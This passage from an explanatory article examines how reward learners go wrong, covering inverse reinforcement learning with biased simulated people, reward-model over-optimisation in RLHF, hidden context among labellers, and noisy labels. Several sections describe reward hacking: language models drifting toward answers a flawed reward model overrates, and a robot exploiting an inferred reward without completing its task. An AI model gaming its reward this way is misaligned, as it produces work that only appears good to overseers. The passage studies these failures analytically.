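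When the learner knows some of the rewards, it trains the planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, freezes it, and then infers the rewards of 1,000 other tasks. When it knows none, it first trains the planner to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal policies and uses it to make an initial estimate of the person's rewards. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 of the person's own policies. Only the starting point for this adjustment relies on the assumption that the person is close to optimal, so the strength of that assumption depends on how long the training runs and how large its steps are. Shah told Filan that this was the first approach he had thought of.

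### Twelve simulated people

Shah and colleagues tested both versions on random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. They simulated six kinds of people:

- an optimal planner
- a naive hyperbolic discounter
- a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter
- a short-sighted planner
- an overconfident planner, who thinks the likeliest result of a move is even likelier than it is
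- an underconfident planner, who makes the opposite mistake

Each kind also had a version that followed the noisily rational formula. The researchers scored each inferred reward by computing the best policy for it and measuring the true reward that policy earned, as a percentage of the maximum.

For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a noisily rational person, then used it to infer the rewards of all twelve. This comparison separates the effect of learning the bias from the effect of using a neural planner. They also ran an exact planner, value iteration with a slightly smoothed maximum, which assumes the person is optimal. The averages below come from their full results.

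| Planner used by the learner | Six people without noise | Six noisy people | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Neural, learned without known rewards | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Neural, assumes a noisily rational person | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Neural, assumes an optimal person | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Exact, assumes an optimal person | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

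Among the neural planners, learning the person's bias worked better on average than assuming one. The gain was largest for the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the version with known rewards scored about 98 per cent and the one that assumed noisy rationality scored about 76. For the noisy overconfident person, however, the planner learned from that person's own behaviour scored 79 per cent, while the one that wrongly assumed noisy rationality scored 84.

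Shah told Filan that knowing some rewards helped less than he had expected. It raised the average by only three points over starting from an optimal planner. With neither the known rewards nor that starting point, the score fell to 2.6 per cent, about the same as with a random reward.

The learner with no starting point was nevertheless the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards, it predicted between 62 and 73 per cent of each person's actions. The exact planner predicted at most 26 per cent, although it inferred the best rewards for people without noise. Several actions are often equally good on these grids, which lowers every method's accuracy. A designer who chose among these learners by predictive accuracy would still have picked one whose rewards were worthless.

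### The cost of an approximate planner

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the bias is "dwarfed" by the loss from using a neural planner instead of an exact one. Their main evidence comes from the optimal person, for whom the exact planner scored 98.1 per cent and the learned planners 86.9 and 86.2. That is a loss of about 11 points, while learning the bias gained about 10 points on average over assuming noisy rationality. The 86.2 figure matches a variant that trains the planner and the rewards in alternation. Training them together scored 88.5.

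For people who make no random errors, the conclusion is well supported. Learning the bias did no better than assuming optimality with the same network, and the exact planner did nine points better than either, although its assumption of optimality was wrong for five of the six people. For people who do make random errors, the exact planner did far worse than the learned ones because it assumed that nobody makes them. A fair comparison would use an exact planner for a noisily rational person, but the researchers did not run one. Shah told Filan he would expect it to do better than the neural version.

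The scoring is also lenient towards a wrong model of the person. Shah explained to Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A biased person who eventually reaches that square reveals where it is, even if they take a strange route. A wrong model would probably lower the score more in a task that required the relative sizes of several rewards, so learning the person's bias might help more there.

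### Computation error

The loss from the neural planner is a computation error, but its effects can look like representation error or optimisation error. Suppose a driver takes the dull town road on Monday to save fuel for a long trip on Thursday, and the learner's planner plans only one day ahead. The learner's model includes fuel and correctly assumes that the driver plans well, but the planner cannot connect Monday's choice to Thursday's trip, so the learner may infer that the driver likes the town road. A designer who noticed the mistake might suspect that the reward class lacked something and add features for shops and scenery. If the reward class could not express a liking for the town road, the learner would fit a low β instead, and the designer might conclude that the driver is careless.

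The network in the experiment probably had a similar limit. Crossing a 14-by-14 grid from corner to corner takes at least 26 moves, and ten repetitions cannot carry much information that far. Shah recalled in the interview that he thought the horizon was too short for the network to reproduce optimal planning exactly.

The experiment isolates computation error by removing the other errors one at a time.

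1. The researchers choose the true reward and simulate the person, so they can check the answer.
2. The learner can give any number to any square. The true reward is therefore in its reward class, and there is no representation error.
3. The simulated person is optimal, and the exact planner assumes an optimal person. There is almost no optimisation error, and the learner scores 98.1 per cent.
4. The researchers replace the exact planner with a neural one that has learned from the same kind of person. The score falls to 86.9 per cent, and the drop of 11.2 points is the computation error.

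The 11.2 points include any error from training the network on too few examples. Nobody can do the same subtraction for a real person, whose reward and planner are both unknown. But a designer can test the learner on simulated people who fit its assumptions exactly. If the learner fails to recover their rewards, the computation is at fault, and neither more features nor a better model of human bias will fix it.

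An exact planner is available only for small problems like these grids. The data were also unrealistic because each of the 8,000 policies gave the person's action on every open square, hundreds of thousands of choices in total. Real people would provide far fewer, and their biases may change from one kind of task to another, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

### Classification and regression

Another way to limit computation error is to fix a behavioural model that makes the calculation easier. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does this with the maximum-causal-entropy model, the variant of noisy rationality with the forward-looking Q. Its method, GenPQR, starts with the logarithm of the person's policy. Under this model, that logarithm differs from the true reward only by the bonus h described earlier, so GenPQR only has to choose h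 instead of searching through rewards and solving a planning problem for each.

The designer settles that choice by fixing the average reward g(s) in each state, using chosen weights μ(a | s) on the actions. Economists often use the simplest case, which puts all the weight on one action and sets its reward to zero. The designer can then derive the reward in three steps.

1. Train a classifier to predict the person's action in each state. The logarithm of its predicted probability is u(s, a).
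2. Solve Q(s, a) = u(s, a) − g(s) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · Σ μ(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′), where the outer sum is over next states and the inner one over actions. This needs only ordinary regression, repeated several times, because the equation contains no maximum over actions.
3. Set R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a′ | s) · Q(s, a′) + g(s).

The driver chooses the river road on 73 mornings in 100, so the log probabilities are −0.31 for the river road and −1.31 for the town road. With a single state, γ at 0.9 and the town road's reward fixed at zero, the equation gives the town road a Q of −1.31/(1 − 0.9) = −13.1 and the river road a Q of −0.31 − 0.9 × 13.1 = −12.1. The river road's reward is the difference between the two Q values, one point, which is correct.

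The paper distinguishes between behavioural misspecification, where the assumed decision model did not produce the behaviour, and statistical misspecification, where the learner's functions cannot represent the true policy or Q. Up to logarithmic factors, and with enough rounds of regression, it bounds the error in the inferred reward by

C/(1 − γ) · [ε + √(d_Q/n) + √(d_π/(p·n))]

Here n is the number of recorded choices, and C grows when the record rarely covers the states and actions that matter for fixing the average reward. Each term in the brackets has a separate cause.

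- The Bellman-approximation error, ε, is how far the regression functions are from being able to represent the right-hand side of the equation in step 2. More data cannot reduce it.
- The regression's statistical error, √(d_Q/n), grows with d_Q, the capacity of those functions, and shrinks with more data.
- The policy-estimation error, √(d_π/(p·n)), comes from the classifier, whose capacity is d_π. It is large when p, the probability of the rarest action, is small, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is hard to estimate.

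The first term combines computation error with a kind of representation error. The learner infers the reward as a difference between Q values, so limiting the functions it can use for Q also limits the rewards it can express.

The bound covers the learner's own errors, but not the gap that optimisation error creates between the reward the model implies and the reward the person actually has. For the driver who wrongly marks the river road down by two points, GenPQR returns a reward of −1 instead of 1, even if every term in the brackets is zero. The method would not detect this error, because the maximum-causal-entropy model can fit any policy that gives every action some chance.

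The paper's simulations use people who follow the assumed model, so they too measure only the learner's errors. In a test with 20 actions, one version of GenPQR estimated both the policy and the average reward in each state from data. With the most data, its mean squared error was 0.210. When the researchers supplied the true policy and the true averages, the error fell to 0.097, so more than half of it came from estimating those two quantities. The researchers isolated the source of error as Shah and colleagues did, but among the parts of a single learner.

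### Skipping the planner

Known rewards can also train a learner that doesn't model how the person plans. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) use pairs of behaviour and known reward to train a network to predict reward directly from behaviour. One part of the network summarises a set of recorded movements as a list of numbers. Another part uses that list to predict the reward of a given state. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and known rewards.

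Schwarzer and colleagues reran the 2019 grid benchmark with a network that takes a whole policy as input. It scored close to the maximum for all six kinds of simulated people and their noisy versions, and did at least as well as the 2019 method with known rewards in every case. They suggest that it avoids a bottleneck in the older method, which must first approximate the person with a neural planner and then work backwards through that approximation. They did not test this explanation separately, and the networks also differ in other ways.

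On simulated robot-arm tasks, the method could even learn from demonstrations that did not attempt the task. The arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrator only reached towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, against 90 per cent with the true reward. Imitation methods made no progress. The method also did well when the demonstrator consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as the right place could be inferred from it.

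This took 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, or 12.8 million known rewards. In a harder test, the arm circled a wrong position. There, 80 tasks with 100 labels each were enough to cover half the distance in a simple reaching task, but only 2 per cent in the pick-and-place task. When the labelled states missed regions that the robot later explored, the learner sometimes inferred a reward that the robot could exploit without completing the task.

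The 2019 verdict therefore no longer holds in general. On the benchmark that produced it, a learner with enough known rewards can now handle unknown biases without the loss from a neural planner. The verdict is still a reason for caution about learning a planner and then inverting it, and the new result does not help a learner that has no known rewards. Both studies used simulated people. Shah told Filan that he now mostly agrees with using the noisily rational model as a default, since it gives every action some chance and makes better actions more likely.

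Schwarzer and colleagues also require new people to resemble those in the training data. They prove that, with unlimited data and a suitable network, the inferred reward approaches the average of the rewards that could explain the observed behaviour, weighted by their probability. Suppose three in four of the walkers who avoid a route on sunny days dislike the sun by two points, like Ben, and the rest don't dislike the sun but have a false belief about a gate, like Cara. If they all behave identically, the learner infers a dislike of 1.5 points for each of them. This estimate minimises the average squared error, but it gives Cara a dislike she doesn't have. In a town where everybody believed the rumour about the gate, the learner would make this mistake about every walker.

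### Where known rewards could come from

Researchers know the rewards of simulated people but not those of real people. Ghosal and colleagues assigned rewards to their participants, which works for coloured tiles. Filan mentions a method from economics that pays people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of the prize, so they should be worth twice as much as one, whatever the prize is worth to the person. But this assumes that people treat probabilities correctly, and misjudging probabilities is one of the biases the learner is supposed to discover.

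When the rewards are unknown, researchers still mostly build some knowledge of human planning into the learner, as Shah and colleagues recommended in 2019. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers a person's goal as a short program and tests each candidate with an explicit planner for robot tasks. The planner allows for limited rationality in both the order of steps and the movements. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) draws on psychological research into how attention and learned habits distort a person's picture of a task.

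Kim and colleagues use no planner model, only a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. They prove that, for some sets of demonstrators, these limits narrow the rewards down almost perfectly, while a learner that models people as noisily rational, with a separate β for each, still infers a reward under which the truly best policy is clearly suboptimal. They prove the same of a learner that uses rankings. But setting the limits requires knowing how badly each person did, which again requires some knowledge of the true reward.

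## How do the two errors show up in preference comparisons?

Chatbot developers can't ask people to demonstrate the ideal answer to every question, so they ask people, called labellers, which of two answers they prefer. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual procedure.

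1. Developers train a language model to imitate example answers.
2. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and a labeller picks the better one.
3. Developers fit a reward model to these choices by maximum likelihood, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers get higher rewards. A penalty on its KL divergence from the original model keeps it from changing too much.

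The reward model is usually another language model, with its next-word prediction layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. That number is a weighted sum of features that the network computes from the prompt and the answer. Representation error arises if the network is too small to compute something labellers care about, such as whether a proof is valid, or if its input omits something relevant, such as who is asking. Optimisation error arises if labellers click carelessly, or if they share a bias that the Bradley-Terry formula does not account for.

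### Reward-model size and over-optimisation

A language model trained against a flawed reward model will drift towards answers that the reward model overrates. The reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers levels off or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how overoptimisation depends on the size of the reward model. They used a large reward model in place of human labellers and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models of many sizes on its labels for pairs of answers. They then tracked the gold reward as they optimised language models against each proxy, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

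If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold reward closely follows

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the size of the proxy and on how many comparisons it learned from. For best-of-n, the gain is largest at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 point when d = 2 and falls to zero when d = 4. A better proxy with the same a and half that b would have a peak gain of 2 points.

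*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes in its summary of the evidence that larger proxies led to higher gold rewards. The size of the language model mattered much less. Larger language models started out better and gained less from optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold rewards was about the same. The KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given divergence.

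A program supplied the labels, so the gap cannot come from human carelessness or bias. But part of the larger network's advantage could be lower error from limited data, since it may learn more from the same number of comparisons, so the experiment doesn't isolate representation error. The gold model is also a neural network and is given the same text as the proxies, so its reward cannot depend on anything outside that text, whereas a person's might.

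*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the number of comparisons to the formula, alongside the KL divergence. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the new law fitted the results with an R² of 97 to 99 per cent. It also held with noisy labels. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reviews work on generative reward models, which write out their judgements, and concludes that better reasoning does not necessarily make a reward model harder to exploit.

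Developers can also train several reward models and distrust answers that the models score differently. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this remedy as practical. It would not reveal a feature that all the models lack, because they could all assign the same wrong reward.

### When more comparisons do not help

Ackermann and colleagues show that over-optimisation can persist with unlimited comparisons. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only represent reward as a straight-line function of length. The original language model writes answers of 50 to 150 words, so the best-fitting line slopes upwards, and more comparisons of these answers only make the estimate of its slope more precise. Training then pushes the language model towards answers of 400 words, where the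 line should slope downwards.

The reward model needs to be accurate for the answers the language model writes now, but it learned from the answers the language model wrote at the start. If the reward class contained the true reward function and the Bradley-Terry formula were right, the same reward would be the best fit for both sets of answers. Developers could therefore test for misspecification by refitting the reward model to the same comparisons with different weights. With enough data, a large change in the fit would mean that either the reward class or the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong, though it would not show which.

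As a remedy, Ackermann and colleagues use such weights to retrain the reward model during the process, giving more weight to pairs of answers that the current language model is more likely to write. In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter language model, their method's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for the standard method, as scored by a gold model.

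It is unclear how much of this gain came from correcting the reward. To keep the estimates stable, the method raises the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair that has become a million times more likely counts at most 1.4 per cent more. The method also changes the KL penalty to measure divergence from the previous stage instead of the original model. In a test with a single random seed, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 71.7 per cent.

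### Careless labels

Some preference datasets may contain many wrong labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program called Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets (*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*). It flagged 1.4 per cent of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39 per cent in HH-RLHF and 48 per cent in SHP. If all the flagged labels in SHP were wrong, its labels would be barely more accurate than coin tosses. But Cleanlab flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions, so it can also flag correct labels that depend on something the model can't represent.

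Random mistakes do little harm if there are enough labels. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. These methods treat an answer's reward as proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability. The paper considers labellers who pick the wrong answer with a fixed probability ε, and labellers who follow the Bradley-Terry formula with an unknown β.

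They proved that the trained model almost always picks the better answer in new pairs as long as

ε ≤ 1/2 − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) )

Here N is the number of comparisons, and γ measures how tightly the examples of each of the two kinds cluster. With many comparisons and tight clusters, the method can therefore tolerate an error rate close to one half. At exactly one half, the labels contain no information, so the model can do no better than chance.

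The theorem concerns only which answer is better, and random mistakes can still distort how much better it is. Suppose a labeller has a β of 1 and 30 per cent of the labels are then flipped at random. A gap of 1 point between two answers will look like 0.37 points and a gap of 3 points will look like 0.76, so the larger gap will seem about twice the smaller one instead of three times. Im and Li also assume that the network's features already place the two kinds of example in different directions, so their result does not cover representation error.

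### Hidden context

Labellers can also disagree when none of them has made a mistake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In one example, low-income students care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, a form of US financial aid.

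In a smaller version with made-up numbers, five students compare answers to the question "How can I pay for university?" Three are not eligible for a grant and two are. Each student always picks the answer worth more to them, and every pair comes up equally often.

| Answer | Value to the 3 ineligible students | Value to the 2 eligible students | Average value | Share of comparisons won | Fitted reward |
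|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no mention of grants | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% | −0.31 |
| B: one sentence on grants | 0.9 | 10 | 4.54 | 70% | 0 |
| C: only about grants | 0 | 9 | 3.6 | 20% | −1.55 |

Sixty per cent of the students prefer A to B. This split alone can't be distinguished from noise in the choices of five identical students who value A 0.41 points more than B and have a β of 1.

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model sets the rewards so that each answer's predicted share of wins matches its actual share. The model therefore ranks answers by how often they win. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option credit for every alternative it beats. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary preference learning follows this rule when there is hidden context.

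In the example, B gets the highest reward although most students prefer A to each of the other answers. Voting theorists call an option like A a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can fail to choose it. Ranking B first may be a good thing here, since B is worth the most on average. But the reward model also ranks A far above C, even though C is worth six times as much on average.

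This happens because a comparison records which answer a student prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues express the difference with one formula:

score(a) = average over z of g(u(a, z))

Here z is the hidden context (the student's eligibility), and u(a, z) is the value of answer a in that context. To get the average value, g leaves u unchanged. To get the Borda count, g replaces u with the fraction of alternatives that are worth less in the same context, so an answer that is slightly better than all the others counts as much as one that is far better.

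The result also depends on which answers the developers include. If they drop C, A's fitted reward is 0.41 points higher than B's, even though the students' preferences haven't changed.

More labels would not change the ranking, and a larger network would not help unless the prompt contained some clue about eligibility. Hidden context is therefore a representation error that looks like noise in the labels. The reward model could learn a separate reward for each group if its input included eligibility. But if the chatbot has to give everyone the same answer, developers still have to decide how to weigh the groups against each other, because the comparisons don't determine those weights.

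### Separating disagreement from quality

A Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two rewards, so it treats an answer that divides people like one that everybody finds mediocre. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each answer both an average reward r and a spread s:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (r(x) − r(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²) )

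Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparisons cannot determine the scale of r and s for the same reason that they cannot separate β from the scale of the reward.

Fang and colleagues set the scale by also asking whether each answer is above each of two fixed quality thresholds, called anchors. If the thresholds are 0 and 2, and 84 per cent of judgements put an answer above 0 and 16 per cent put it above 2, its average is 1 and its spread is about 1. If the figures for another answer are 60 and 40 per cent, its average is also 1 but its spread is about 4, so it is much more divisive.

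Their error bound has separate terms for the learner's limited capacity and its limited data. Leaving out constants, the error in the average and the spread is at most

K^(−m/D) + √(K/n) + √(K/nₐ)

K is the number of adjustable functions the learner can combine, D is the number of features, and m measures how smooth the true functions are. The learner has n comparisons and nₐ anchor labels. The first term is approximation error, a form of representation error, which falls as K grows. The other two terms are estimation error, which falls with more data but rises with K, so a larger model needs more labels.

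The theory separates the two terms but does not give a practical way to measure them. Im and Li give 4,096 as the number of features in Llama models. With D = 4,096, m = 2 and the best choice of K, a billion times more data would lower the bound by only about 1 per cent. The theory also takes the network's features as given, so the approximation term leaves out anything those features miss. The bound doesn't include optimisation error either, because it assumes that the labels follow the model's formula.

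Anchors raised the RewardBench accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref from 71.7 per cent to between 78.4 and 82.1 per cent. But on a second benchmark, PPE-P, two versions with anchors scored 56.3 and 58.2 per cent, slightly below the ordinary model's 59.3. The anchor labels came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges. Fang and colleagues did not give the comparison models this extra information, so it could explain part of the improvement. Choosing answers by a low quantile of the predicted reward, which penalises spread, also gave higher gold rewards.

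### A few clean labels

Another approach is to pay for a small set of reliable labels and use it to correct the rest. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, do this for ratings of single answers, such as likes, instead of comparisons. They estimate two error rates for each answer: μ, the chance that a good answer gets a bad rating, and ν, the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. If q is the observed share of good ratings, the true share is

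(q − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

For example, if μ is 0.3, ν is 0.1 and 58 per cent of the ratings are good, the true share is 0.48/0.6, or 80 per cent. The noisy ratings alone aren't enough to work this out, because they would look the same if there were no errors and the true share were 58 per cent. CleanRM adjusts its estimates of the error rates until the corrected ratings resemble the clean ones for similar answers. It then corrects the training loss in a similar way.

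The researchers kept 5 per cent of the labels clean and flipped some of the others, with a probability that varied between answers. In one test they also varied the size of the language model behind the reward model, so the results show the effects of both label errors and capacity. The table gives R² on clean test data, where 1 is perfect.

| Language model | Noisy labels, uncorrected | Noisy labels, corrected |
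|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.611 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.670 | 0.776 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.635 | 0.776 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.673 | 0.808 |

Correcting the labels raised R² by 0.11 to 0.15, while a larger model raised it by 0.01 to 0.06. Both small models with corrected labels did better than both large models without correction. However, the researchers chose how much noise to add, so this does not show that label errors generally matter more than model size. The corrected models also had clean labels that the uncorrected ones lacked.

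Calling a label clean also assumes that there is one right answer. To illustrate noise, the researchers describe two good replies, one offering practical help and the other reassurance. They assume the practical reply is truly preferred and treat votes for the reassuring one as noise, although those votes could equally reflect hidden context. If only ineligible students supplied the clean labels about university funding, CleanRM could treat the eligible students' choices as errors and correct them.

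### Assuming the wrong β

In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a learner overestimates how careful people are. Their method infers one reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops, using a separate formula for each. They simulated comparisons with a β of 0.01 while the learner assumed 5, and demonstrations with a β of 0.1 while it assumed 10. The table shows scores on two small grids, with 0 for random behaviour and 100 for close to optimal.

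| Feedback the learner used | Right β | Wrong β for comparisons | Wrong β for demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 59 and 80 | 47 and 20 | – |
| Demonstrations only | 80 and 95 | – | 15 and 10 |
| All four types | 100 and 100 | 90 and 90 | 38 and 50 |

The other types of feedback made up for bad comparisons but not for bad demonstrations. Each figure is an average of ten runs, with standard errors of up to about 17 points.

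The test does not isolate the effect of a wrong β. At a β of 0.01, a labeller who compares two options one point apart picks the better one only 50.25 per cent of the time, so the comparisons contained almost no information, and even a learner that knew the true β could have learned little from them. To measure the harm from the wrong β, the researchers would have to give the same noisy labels to a learner with the right one. A wrong β could matter here even if the labels were informative, because the learner's prior favours rewards of a certain size, so the learner cannot freely rescale them to compensate.

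### Relabelling, a larger model and more data

A developer with a poor reward model can have the same pairs labelled again, train a larger model or collect more comparisons. Asking the same labeller twice reveals random slips, as it did with the three walkers. The student labellers, however, would give the same answers every time but still disagree with one another. Datasets such as MultiPref, where several people label each pair, show how often people disagree but not whether each person would repeat their own choice.

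Majority voting works well against slips but not against hidden context. With five independent votes per pair, a 20 per cent slip rate produces a wrong majority only about 6 per cent of the time. If students genuinely disagree over A and B, collecting more votes will only confirm the 60–40 split.

To test whether the reward model is too small, the developer can train a larger one on the same labels and compare the two on new pairs with carefully checked labels. An improvement suggests that the smaller model lacked capacity, although the larger one may need less data. The training labels are a poor test because a large network can memorise their errors. More comparisons will help if the problem is limited data or random slips. If the error stops falling as comparisons are added, the reward class or the behavioural model is probably wrong. The new test pairs should include answers from the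 optimised language model, because over-optimisation appears in those answers.

| Cause of the poor reward | Same person labels again | Other people label the same pairs | Larger model | More comparisons of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model too small | Same choices | Mostly agree | Helps | Help only up to a point |
| Hidden context | Same choices | Disagree | Doesn't help | Don't help |
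| Random slips | Some choices change | Majority is usually right | May memorise the slips | Help |
| Shared bias | Same choices | Agree | Learns the bias better | Strengthen the bias |

None of these checks reveals a bias that all the labellers share. For example, Pan and colleagues note that language models acting as judges often favour long answers that are factually wrong. To discover this bias, the developer would have to check the answers for accuracy and assume that people want true answers more than long ones.
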